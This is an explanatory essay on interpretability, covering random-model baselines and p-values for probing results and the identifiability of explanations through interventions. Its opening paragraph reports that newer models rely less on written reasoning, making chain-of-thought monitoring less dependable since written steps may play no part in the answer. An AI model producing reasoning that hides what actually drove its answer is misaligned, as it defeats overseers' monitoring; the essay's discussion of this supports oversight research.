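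One reason for the change is that a model's written reasoning is becoming less dependable. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability is how well someone can catch problems by reading what a model writes. It differs from faithfulness, since an accurate account could still leave out what a monitor needs. Neither result shows that the written steps are false. But if a model had to write down its steps to reach an answer, those steps probably contributed to it. A model that can reach the answer without writing may write steps that played no part, and a reader can't tell the difference from the text.

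### Explanations as statistical hypotheses

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the pictures, because the researchers had tested a great many spots without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual 5% threshold, 1,000 independent tests on noise produce about 50 false positives.

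*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that many explanations of neural networks have a similar problem, and proposes treating each one as a statistical hypothesis. The simplest test applies the same method to $B$ random models. Let $T$ measure how well an explanation fits, for example the accuracy of a classifier. The p-value is

$$\hat p=\frac{1+\text{number of random models with } T_b\ge T_{\text{trained}}}{B+1}.$$

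If training made no difference, the trained model would be just one more draw, equally likely to take any rank among the $B+1$ models. Without ties, its chance of coming first would be $1/(B+1)$, which is therefore the smallest p-value the test can give:

| Number of random models | p-value if none does as well | p-value if one does as well |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.167 | 0.333 |
| 20 | 0.048 | 0.095 |
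| 100 | 0.0099 | 0.0198 |

With 20 random models, the result is significant at the 5% level only if the trained model beats all of them. Testing several layers requires more random models. An engineer who tests 12 layers and divides the threshold by 12 needs a p-value of at most 0.05/12, or 1/240, which requires at least 239 random models.

Comparing a language model with random models changes the results of probing, in which researchers train a simple classifier to read a property from a model's activations. Probes told favourable from unfavourable film reviews better than chance at every layer of BERT. But no layer did significantly better than the corresponding layers of 100 random BERTs, although BERT's advantage grew in the later layers. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than those of the random BERTs.

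The other layers may still contain the information despite these results. The word "the" is an article whatever the model's weights are, and much of this information survives a pass through random layers. Comparing with guessing shows whether a layer contains the information, and comparing with random models shows how much training added.

The choice of random model matters for the same reason. In another experiment, probes predicted the locations of places from the activations of a small Pythia model. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. Comparing the trained model with a fully randomized one would therefore have led researchers to attribute to the later layers information that was already in the embeddings. When they kept the trained embeddings and randomized the other weights, the figure fell to about 38% by the last layer. The trained model's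 last layers did significantly better than that, so they had added or preserved information about location.

A statistically significant difference can still be small. An interpretability score of 0.90 could differ significantly from a baseline of 0.87 if the scores varied little between runs. Researchers therefore also need to report how far the trained model's score exceeds the baseline.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that such tests need not take much computation, since many methods require no retraining. This is less true of sparse autoencoders, which took Korznikov and colleagues about 12 hours each to train on a single processor. At that rate, 20 random versions would take about ten days.

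### When several explanations fit

Beating random models is a low bar, as the proposal acknowledges, because several incompatible explanations of the same model may all clear it. The larger part of the proposal therefore treats an explanation $e$ as a simplified model that must answer questions about the real one. Its error is

$$L(e)=\mathbb{E}_{q\sim\mu}\big[D(\text{the model's answer to }q,\ \text{the answer that } e \text{ gives})\big],$$

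where $\mu$ is the chosen range of questions and $D$ measures how far apart two answers are. Researchers also have to state which kinds of explanation they allow. If exactly one of these has the smallest error, the explanation is identifiable. If several do, researchers should report all of them.

A tiny example in the same work shows how this can happen. A model copies its input $X$, which is 0 or 1, into two components, $A$ and $B$, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1, so the output always equals $X$. This remains true if either component is removed, so someone could explain the model by $A$ alone or by $B$ alone. Both explanations are perfect by this test and equally simple, so preferring simpler explanations doesn't help choose between them.

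Another kind of question does. Set $X$ to 0, but force $A$ to be 1:

| | Output when $X=0$ and $A$ is forced to 1 |
|---|---|
| The real model | 1 |
| Explanation by $A$ alone | 1 |
| Explanation by $B$ alone | 0 |
| Explanation by $A$ and $B$ | 1 |

This rules out $B$ alone, and forcing $B$ to be 1 likewise rules out $A$ alone, so only the explanation with both components remains.

The proposal doesn't prevent researchers from choosing questions that favour a preferred explanation, but it requires them to state the choice so that others can object. Shanklin and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about removal tests. The harder problem is finding the right questions. In the example, anyone can see that forcing $A$ and $B$ separately will settle the matter. But a large language model may have many redundant pathways that operate only in certain contexts, and nobody knows in advance which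 interventions will distinguish them.
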